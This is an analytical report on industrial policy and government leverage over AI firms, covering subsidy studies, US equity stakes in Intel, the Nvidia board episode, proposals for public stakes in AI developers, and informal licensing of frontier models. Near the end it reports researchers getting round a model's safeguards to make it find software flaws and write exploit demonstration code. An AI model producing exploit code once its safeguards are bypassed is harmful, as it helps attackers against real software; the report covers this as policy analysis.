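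The study's estimate of the size of the subsidies is its weakest part. If something else made it cheaper to open a shipyard in China after 2006, the estimate would include that as government support. The estimates of production subsidies held up when the economists allowed for steady improvement over time and when they left out the newest yards. The ranking of the three types of subsidy is probably more reliable than the total, because it also fits what happened to the new yards.

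If judged only by output, Chinese shipbuilding would look like a success similar to South Korea's. Lane's results do not show whether Park's industrial drive was better value for money than China's support for shipbuilding.

### Choosing a few firms or spreading support

Barwick and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if, from 2014, the government had supported only the 56 yards with the highest expected profits. Profits would have risen by 71 yuan for every 100 yuan of support, compared with 37 yuan if it had supported every yard. This result favours concentrating support on the firms expected to be most profitable.

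*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) seems to point the other way. It starts from a simple theory in which two capable firms that are free to choose often make different products to avoid competing with each other. If the government supports a whole sector, both firms have a reason to enter it, and each must then become more productive to get ahead. Support for a single firm does not have this effect.

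To test this, they used records of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, mostly leaving out foreign and state-controlled firms. For each firm, they measured how evenly the government had divided subsidies among the other firms in its city and industry. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of those other firms' shares of the money, so it is 0 if one firm gets everything and 0.9 if ten firms get equal amounts.

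Moving from a score of 0 to 1 for how evenly subsidies were spread was associated with about 3.9 percent higher productivity. The corresponding figures were roughly 9 to 10 percent for tax holidays and 6 to 8 percent for cheap loans. A single policy change would rarely cover that whole range, so the practical gains are smaller. The link between even subsidies and productivity became about three times as strong when the economists gave more weight to subsidies for young firms, but it did not strengthen when they gave more weight to large firms.

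Aghion and colleagues left out each firm's own subsidy so that governments' tendency to back winners would not distort the result. They also followed the same firms over time, which controls for fixed differences between them. But governments did not assign the subsidies at random, so the estimates could still include the effects of other changes. For example, a city that starts to distribute subsidies more evenly may also be improving its courts or cutting red tape. Aghion and colleagues expected subsidies to work better in sectors that were already competitive, but found no significant effect of targeting those sectors.

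The two studies of China conflict less than they seem to. The shipbuilding industry already had hundreds of yards, so paying for more added little competition and a lot of idle capacity. Aghion and colleagues mostly measured changes in firms' productivity, while Barwick and colleagues measured what the public money bought, and a policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Together, the studies support helping several capable firms that compete with one another, but not paying every firm that wants to enter.

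The findings conflict on how well new firms perform. Young firms were on average more productive in the broad sample of manufacturers, but new shipyards were less efficient than established ones. A government would need to know which pattern its own industry follows, and it may not find out until it has spent the money.

### What political connections buy

Concentrating support on the best firms works only if officials can identify them. In 2014 China published a "White List" of shipyards that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues could match 56 of the listed yards to their data, and only 31 of those were among the 56 yards that their model ranked highest. State-owned yards made up 65 percent of the government's choices, compared with 55 percent of the model's top 56.

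The economists suggest that officials may have lacked information or given in to interest groups. The list alone cannot prove favouritism, because officials may have valued state yards for building warships. But the preference for state-owned firms extended well beyond shipbuilding. In the records Aghion and colleagues used, about 25 percent of state-owned manufacturers received subsidies in 2007, compared with 12 percent of private domestic ones. Private domestic firms also paid nearly twice the interest rate that state-owned firms paid, even though state-owned firms tended to be less productive.

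Companies can be tied to the government by employing politicians, as well as through state ownership. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), in *Connecting to Power*, studied ties through employment in Italy, where local politicians often hold jobs in private firms. Municipal, provincial and regional politicians there issue permits and licences and run many public services. The economists combined company accounts, employment records, patents, election results and a national register of local politicians for 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one local politician.

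On average, only 4.5 percent of firms in an industry employed politicians, but these firms provided about a third of all jobs. Compared with their direct competitors, market leaders employed the most politicians relative to their size and innovated the least. Firms that employed politicians were more likely to survive, and their sales and workforce grew faster, but their productivity did not. The politicians earned more than their co-workers, and the gap widened with their political rank.

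These patterns alone do not show that connections help a firm, because a growing firm may simply hire more people, including politicians. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared firms that already employed a politician from a party that narrowly won an election with firms that employed one from a party that narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be alike. After the vote, the firms on the winning side grew much more, but again they did not become more productive.

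This is the strongest evidence on political ties in any of these studies, but it measures only what a firm gains when its politician belongs to the majority instead of the opposition. It does not compare connected firms with unconnected ones or show which favours produced the growth.

The effect on whole industries is less certain. Industries with more politically connected firms had fewer new entrants, lower growth and lower productivity. Akcigit and colleagues explain this with a model in which a politician helps a firm get around bureaucracy. This help makes the firm more efficient in the short run, but rivals still face the full burden, so fewer of them enter and the firm has less need to innovate. Decline could also lead to political connections, since old firms in a declining industry may turn to politicians when they lack better ideas.

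### Solyndra and the failures nobody sees

Opponents of government stakes in technology companies often cite Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels. In 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company. Solyndra's panels did not use silicon, which was expensive when the company developed them. When the price of silicon collapsed, ordinary panels became much cheaper, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Taxpayers lost about half a billion dollars.

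Defenders of industrial policy usually reply that failures are easier to see than missed opportunities. Journalists and legislators can investigate the debt a bankrupt company leaves, but nobody investigates a company that was never founded because it couldn't get funding. If Park's government had accepted the World Bank's judgement in 1969 and not built South Korea's steel mill, no auditor would have recorded the missing steel industry as a loss.

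A fund that backs risky technologies should also expect some failures. The Department of Energy lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla in 2010, and Tesla repaid the loan early, in 2013. But because the government's support took the form of loans, taxpayers bore most of the loss when Solyndra failed and got little more than interest from Tesla. Shares would have given them part of Tesla's gain, but would also have created conflicts of interest, because the state would have owned part of a company it regulates.

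One weakness of the reply is that the costs of subsidies can be invisible too. If the government had left the $535 million with taxpayers or lent it to someone else, the money might have paid for something better, but nobody can point to that either. A list of famous failures is therefore no better as evidence than a list of famous successes. A fair test would count every project in a programme and consider what the money could have done elsewhere, but few governments publish enough information for such a test.

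### Where economists agree and disagree

Economists are less hostile to industrial policy than they used to be. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review the recent research and find that it offers "a more positive take" than earlier work. The older studies mostly compared the performance of supported industries with that of others, which is hard to interpret because governments may choose industries that were already weak or strong. If a government protects its weakest industries, protection will look harmful even where it helps, and if it backs its strongest, useless support will look effective.

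Juhász and colleagues also stress that results depend on context. Many economists have therefore moved from asking whether governments should have industrial policies to how they should design them. The shipbuilding study, for example, takes the choice of industry as given and compares the policy tools.

Researchers agree less on how much industrial policy contributed to East Asia's growth. *Manufacturing revolutions*, Lane's VoxDev summary of the South Korean research, reports no consensus on whether such policies work. Earlier studies found that protected South Korean industries were less productive and that Japan's support did not go to the industries that developed most. Lane has answered part of this criticism but also co-wrote the 2024 review, so Lane's work and the review are not independent judgements on South Korea.

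Economists also disagree about how often firms learn by producing. Lane found signs that the targeted South Korean industries produced goods more cheaply and became more productive as they gained experience, and that plants learned from one another, though these results are only correlations. Barwick and colleagues found no such learning in Chinese shipyards, probably because the technology for building tankers and bulk carriers was decades old. The learning argument for subsidies is therefore probably stronger for a new technology than for a mature one.

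### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI is new and changes quickly, so firms probably still have a lot to learn from building it. Its users could benefit too. If cheaper steel helped the South Korean industries that bought it, cheaper AI could help hospitals, banks and manufacturers, and those gains may exceed the AI companies' profits. But the gains depend on access, and a government could keep the most capable AI systems for its own agencies or a few favoured firms.

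The shipbuilding results suggest that subsidising AI during a boom is risky. AI companies are already investing heavily, so extra subsidies may mainly push up the price of chips, electricity and engineers. Idle data centres would probably waste even more of the money than idle shipyards did, because AI chips lose value within a few years, while a shipyard can wait for demand to recover. If several countries subsidise AI at once, much of what each gains may come at the others' expense, as it did in shipbuilding.

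South Korea's use of exports to discipline firms is harder to copy in frontier AI, which has no reliable export price. Companies sell access to models abroad, but investors may be covering part of the cost, some developers give their models away, and governments restrict some sales for security reasons. A large foreign market share could therefore reflect either a model's quality or just a subsidized price.

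Frontier AI also has few producers. Aghion and colleagues studied subsidies spread over many firms, and China could let half its shipyards close without losing the industry. A country with two or three frontier developers has few rivals to set against one another and may be unable to let any of them fail. It would also be hard to learn from experience which policies work. Lane compared 278 industries over 17 years, but nobody can run a similar comparison on a handful of AI companies. South Korea's export gains took about a decade to appear in full, and in that time the technology an AI policy targets would change greatly.

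Earlier industrial policies had military uses too. Park wanted steel for weapons, and China's shipyards probably helped its navy. But before a ruler can use steel against anyone, factories have to make it into weapons and soldiers have to use them, and many people along the way can refuse to cooperate. An AI system that reads documents for a tax office can also search them for the government's critics, with little new equipment and few extra staff. None of these studies measured this risk, because steel mills and shipyards did not create it. A frontier AI programme could therefore match South Korea's economic results and still leave the country with a government much harder to restrain.

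## Subsidies, computing power and government shareholdings

For decades the US government mostly supported companies with grants, loans and contracts. Since 2025 the Trump administration has often asked for shares in return. By autumn 2026 it had announced 43 deals that gave it shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, puts the spending at about $30 billion.

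Fourteen of the deals are in the chip sector, and at least 16 are with companies in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Nine more are with quantum computing companies. The government has not announced a stake in any leading model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so this money has reached frontier AI mainly through its suppliers.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, including grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* puts the holding at 433.3 million shares, or about $20.50 each. Mint reports that the stake's value later peaked at $61 billion, then dropped to roughly $41 billion as Intel's share price fell.

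Taxpayers have gained about $32 billion on paper from the government's Intel shares, the kind of profit they missed when the government lent money to Tesla instead of buying its shares. They will receive the money only if the government sells, and selling a tenth of the company could push the price down. Part of the gain came from Intel's other shareholders, who had expected the company to get the same money without giving up any shares.

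The exchange loosened the conditions on public money. When it announced the deal, Intel said the government would give up its rights to claw back $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the profits from them. Unlike a performance condition, a shareholding pays off whenever the share price rises, whatever the company has achieved. The government kept one safeguard. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, far below the recent price.

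The US government's stake in Intel carries few formal powers. Intel described it in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. This protects the company from political instructions but makes it harder for other shareholders to outvote the board. If every share is voted and the state backs the board, opponents need more than 55 percent of the remaining shares to win. A state could stay neutral by splitting its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

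The formal terms also leave out how the deal came about. Days before announcing the deal, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed. Tan may have thought the terms were good for Intel, or may have felt unable to refuse.

The legal basis for the portfolio is uncertain. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue, the last time the government bought into companies on a large scale. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*) that the current administration has improvised its portfolio without legislation. According to Mint, some deals extend the older work of a federal development finance agency, but many use custom structures with untested legal authority. A court challenge may be slow to come because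 the company giving up shares, which has the most obvious reason to sue, has usually agreed to the deal.

Several departments negotiate these deals, with "no chief investment officer" to manage the whole portfolio, according to Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies can therefore approach more than one department, and outsiders have more difficulty telling whether similar firms got similar terms.

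### Nvidia and the White House

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI systems. In November 2026 the White House helped decide who would lead the company, although the US government owns no stake in it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after disclosing personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. News reports had linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major customer for Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang has said he does not believe he gave her sensitive information. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors on 17 November that the directors had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to bring Huang back.

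Six days later the same board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," Trump told the broadcaster CNBC. "And I convinced them." TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return* relays a report by the news site Semafor that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's A Threat To Lose Him'*, Semafor also reported that Vice President JD Vance was involved and that Huang was pitched to both men as a defender of open-source AI.

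Nvidia's directors wanted to know whether Jensen Huang's return as CEO would endanger national security. According to a company statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026), the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and on this basis saw no risk. The statement did not name the officials. Trump wrote that the Attorney General had confirmed the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

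The Justice Department, which the Attorney General runs, was conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed at the time. The Free Press Journal reports that the department was also investigating Nvidia. The government was therefore vouching for the head of a company it was still investigating. The directors could hardly check an assurance based on intelligence, and any prosecutor who later finds wrongdoing will have to contradict the president.

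It is hard to tell how much Trump's intervention mattered. Some investors thought Huang had left too quickly, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the day the board reversed itself. The directors may have been ready to change their minds anyway. But Nvidia needs federal permission to export its best chips, and a board in that position would find it hard to refuse a president. Trump had also threatened the company, at least in private. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Trump admitted he had considered breaking Nvidia up to create competition, until he learned how hard that would be.

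Trump also had a personal stake in Nvidia. His accounts held between $13 million and $58 million of its stock at the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*. The range is wide because officials only have to disclose holdings in broad bands on federal forms. A year earlier the accounts had held between $615,000 and $1.3 million, according to a CNBC analysis summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump's accounts traded up to $97.5 million in Nvidia shares*. The Financial Times estimated that Huang's return added between $1.3 million and $15 million to the holding's value, IBTimes UK's *Trump Admits He Personally Pushed to Reinstate NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* reports. That gain is on paper, and the number of shares the accounts still held is not publicly known.

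The White House replied that outside financial institutions manage the accounts. ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) reports a spokesman's statement that computer-based portfolios copy recognised stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what the portfolios buy or sell. CNBC found no evidence that Trump directed any of the trades.

If that is right, Trump did not pick the shares. He still has a conflict of interest, because the disclosure forms are public and he gains from a higher price whoever bought the stock. Richard Painter, a former chief White House ethics lawyer, told CBS News that the federal law that bars officials from taking part in decisions that enrich them does not cover the president.

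Personal profit is still a weak explanation for what Trump did. Even $15 million is only about 0.25 percent of his fortune, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion. He also had two other motives, either of which would have been enough. He often cites the stock market as a measure of his success, and he argued that the country needs Huang to keep its lead over China. Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not known Trump owned Nvidia stock and did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

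Trump has also considered a government stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor reported on 1 December that White House officials took the idea seriously, although Trump had not raised it with the company.

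The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. Nvidia is worth about $3.7 trillion, so a 10 percent stake would cost $370 billion, roughly twelve times what the government has spent on its entire portfolio. It would have to find that money or offer Nvidia something else the company wants. The government already takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for allowing them.

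### OpenAI's 5 percent and Sanders's 50

OpenAI has offered the government shares without asking for money. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from July that the company had discussed the idea with officials. Under the proposal, other leading American developers would also give up 5 percent, and a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth, would hold the shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the arrangement would let the public share in the gains from AI.

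A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year, every American would get about $6 a year. Equal stakes in several other companies would raise that amount, but the offer would still add little to household incomes unless the companies grew enormously.

OpenAI had other reasons to offer the government a stake. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea in early 2025, before that summer's disputes with Washington. But by July the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to the government could shield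 OpenAI from future regulation. A company that expects strict rules might consider gentler ones worth 5 percent of its shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer in his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which would make AI companies hand over half of their equity in a one-time transfer of shares. The bill would apply to firms with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Sanders argues that the public should share in the profits because developers trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge.

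The fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that money would also go to housing and other public needs. All these sums depend on share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money when Sanders introduced the bill, and companies without profits rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments.

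Sanders also wants the public to have power over the companies. His bill would give the government votes and board seats along with the shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A seven-member commission would use these powers. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would block decisions that hurt the American people, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office. They would also have to give up their own financial interests in the companies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*.

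These rules make it harder for a president to fill the commission with loyalists, but they work badly if one party controls both the White House and the Senate and Congress supplies a weak list. Seven people would then hold half the votes in every large American AI company. At present, a developer that refuses an improper government request can expect its rivals to decide for themselves. A single commission with votes in all these companies could remove that protection.

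Neither plan has become law. OpenAI's plan might need an act of Congress, and no other developer is known to have accepted it. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sanders's bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if Sanders reintroduced it in a Senate controlled by Democrats, it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If it passed, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

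### When the owner is also the regulator

The state's roles as regulator, customer and competition authority conflict more sharply once it also owns shares, as Kalash warned. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. CSIS gives export controls as an example, because the US government owns shares in one chipmaker and also decides what the whole industry may sell abroad.

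The problem with a government shareholding is mainly that it gives the state a reason to care which firm wins. The federal government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits, a bigger claim than a 5 percent shareholding, but it taxes Intel and its rivals at the same rate. If a customer moves from one American company to another that is equally profitable, tax revenue stays about the same, but a government that owns shares only in the first company loses money.

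Equal stakes in all the leading developers, as OpenAI proposed, would remove much of that problem. The state would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers, foreign rivals and free models, and it would lose money from strict industry-wide rules. If a safety regulator blocked a new model and this cut the value of an $852 billion company by a tenth, the state would lose $4.3 billion on a 5 percent stake and $42.6 billion on a 50 percent stake. The regulator should ignore such losses when public safety is at risk, but a finance minister counting on the money may not let it.

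The Decoder notes that a government with shares in AI companies would also have a reason to bail them out with public money. A government without shares can face the same pressure once public services depend on a company, but owning shares would add a visible loss on the government's own books if the company failed.

The case for public stakes is strongest where the state would spend the money anyway, since taxpayers then bear the risk of loss with or without shares. CSIS adds that public investment can attract private money by signalling that a company matters to the state, which it says may have happened at Intel. It also warns of cronyism, because companies with friends in government could use them to get this valuable signal. The American deals are too recent to show which effect is larger.

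Stakes might also make AI more acceptable to people who fear for their jobs. But a payment does not give anyone a say over the strongest systems, and people who get $1,000 a year from AI companies may be less willing to support rules that would reduce that income.

### Contests, cheap computing and venture funds

Other governments have put less money into AI companies and attached different terms.

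| Scheme | What the firm receives | What the state gets back | Where favouritism could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stake in Intel | $8.9 billion it had already won | 9.9 percent of the shares, with few rights | Private negotiation |
| South Korean model contest | Use of government GPUs | Domestic models | Marks from judges |
| Indian computing scheme | Cheap GPU time | Domestic models, possibly shares | Choice of developers |
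| British AI fund | Investment | Shares | Choice of start-ups |
| Chinese government venture funds | Early investment | Shares, often with a say in decisions | Choice of firms, and later decisions inside them |

South Korea's contest comes closest to a performance condition because it eliminates teams in stages. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. In the first round, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. The ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud in January 2026. Naver had scored well, but its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry required teams to build their own. Motif joined as an extra team and was eliminated in August 2026, leaving LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

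The ministry showed that it was willing to withdraw support from a powerful firm when it eliminated Naver. The loss may have hurt Naver less than it seems, since the same ministry chose Naver's consortium for the cybersecurity project eight months later. That choice is reasonable if Naver was the best candidate for different work, but a company that expects another programme has less to fear from failing in the current one. The contest also leaves room for judgement, because expert marks and decisions about what counts as a team's own work are harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score.

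India subsidises computing. Private cloud companies supply the GPUs, and the government pays part of the hourly charge for developers it approves. In 2025 it chose a start-up called Sarvam to build a domestic language model and gave it the use of 4,096 GPUs for six months. The government can easily end this support by ceasing to pay, without leaving a state data centre idle, but firms still have reason to lobby for approval. The government has also considered taking shares in Sarvam in return for its help. It would then own part of Sarvam while deciding how much subsidised computing Sarvam's rivals get.

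In 2026, Britain launched a £500 million (about $675 million) venture fund to support domestic AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. Large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, or roughly the value of the British fund every 14 hours. The fund can help young companies with specialised products, but it is far too small to create a frontier developer or give the British state much power over the strongest systems.

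China has invested in AI through government-backed venture funds for more than a decade. Among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture money, 71 percent got the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Private investors may have treated state investment as a sign of quality or political protection. Officials may also invest earlier than private funds do. The figure excludes firms that received state money but never attracted a private investor, so it cannot show how well officials choose firms.

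The Chinese stakes often come with rights over company decisions. A small holding with such rights can give officials more control than a large passive one, so the percentage a state owns is a poor guide to how much it controls. The United States has used this method outside AI, through a golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain company decisions.

### A fund with limited votes

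Supporters of public ownership can answer part of the conflict-of-interest objection by putting the shares outside ministers' control. In a ring-fenced fund, an independent body holds the shares under its own law, ministers cannot tell it how to vote or when to sell, and a fixed formula sets its payouts. According to TAG24, Norway's sovereign wealth fund also limits its stake in any public company to 10 percent, a fifth of what Sanders proposes.

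Such a fund would fix several faults in the American portfolio. One manager would be responsible for the results, and companies could not bargain with several departments for special terms. A president could not use the fund's votes to remove an executive or reward a friend. If the fund bought the same percentage of every large AI company, it would also have little reason to favour one over another.

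The treasury and the public would still gain from high AI profits, so the pressure against strict regulation would remain. A government could reduce that pressure by keeping its shareholdings small or by letting the fund invest in many industries. It could also tax AI companies instead of owning shares in them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs to the technology. A tax raises little from companies until they make a profit, but their shares can gain value long before that.

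Limited votes would also defeat one of Sanders's aims, which is to let the public block harmful decisions, because the fund could not vote against management. But if the fund had enough votes to overrule a company, people would have a reason to try to take control of the fund. It is probably safer to use the fund to share the money and to leave control of dangerous systems to laws that apply to every developer, whoever owns it.

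A ring-fenced fund would have made no difference to the Nvidia episode, because the government had no shares in the company to vote and no seat on its board. Trump could telephone Nvidia, which depended on his administration's decisions about its exports.

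## Licences and control over who may use a model

Since spring 2026, US officials have had much the same control over developers of the strongest AI models as export licences give them over Nvidia, although no statute requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

### How a permission becomes a source of power

Officials can cost a developer a lot of money by delaying a model, even if they never refuse to approve it. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $5 million a day while it is the best on the market, and rivals will catch up in 90 days. Releasing it immediately would earn an extra $450 million. If officials hold the model back for 30 days, the rivals keep working, so the developer permanently loses $150 million of that. Officials can usually find a defensible reason for another week of checks.

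A company will make large concessions to avoid such a loss. The government might openly charge for the permission, or it might want something unrelated, such as a cheaper contract or a chatbot that gives more favourable answers about the president. It doesn't have to threaten the company. Suppose granting a request would cost the company $20 million, and the company thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a 30-day hold by 20 percentage points. Refusing would then cost $30 million on average, so the company agrees, and its agreement is formally voluntary.

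Officials can also use permissions to help their friends. If they clear one developer's model a month before a rival's, the first developer can sign up customers who may never switch. With AI, officials can also favour certain users by giving them access to a model before others. A bank with early access could search its own software for flaws months before its competitors could.

All of this depends on discretion, so published rules limit it here as they do with subsidised chips.

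### The request about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but offered it only to selected partners. Because the model had such strong hacking abilities, the company wanted these partners to strengthen their defences first. Anthropic then planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and the White House objected, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

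Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report on why officials kept other customers from using Anthropic's Mythos model. They feared that its capabilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic did not have enough compute to serve more customers and the government at the same time. The worry about compute had less to do with security, since the government used Mythos itself and keeping other customers out protected its own supply.

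Transformer points out that the White House had no specific legal power to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Refusing would have risked worsening an already bad relationship with the government, since the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Others call it de facto licensing, meaning that firms wait for official approval even though no law requires it.

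The White House then tried to set up a formal process. In May it invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next day. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he dropped the draft after a few last-minute phone calls, even though it claimed no mandatory authority over the companies. The callers reportedly included David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Informal government gives power both to officials and to anyone who can reach the president by phone.

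### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing new models.

The process starts with a classified test of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company may therefore spend heavily on training a model without knowing whether it will face a review.

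Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. But the order sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and gives those rejected no way to appeal.

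Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But Trump did not promise that agencies would refrain from using other laws to the same effect, and a later clause preserves their existing powers. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, which is that a major developer can decline to take part if the process really is voluntary, and the government may never test the most important model. Officials who want every model tested therefore have a reason to pressure developers to take part.

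### The 19-day shutdown of Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the department directed the company to cut off both from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

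Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order came three days after Fable's launch, though Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

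Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* instead cites concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Both accounts may be true, but the public has seen neither the evidence nor the reasoning behind the order. The two problems would call for different remedies, because a better filter can fix a hole in Fable's safeguards but can't address an untrustworthy partner's access to Mythos.

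The public evidence on the Amazon findings favours Anthropic. The company tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the demonstration. These are a company's tests of its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary.

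Anthropic got Fable back online by training a new filter and making commitments to the government. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised expanded early access to some future models, staff to work with official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In a letter four days earlier, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

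These concessions served public purposes, and nobody has shown that an official gained personally from them. But several had little to do with the flaw that Amazon reported, and a government that could obtain compute and early access this way could obtain other things too.

### Who got the models first

Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In the spring the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the earlier version to 120 companies. By the end of June about as many organisations had access to the new version, but the government now approved the list.

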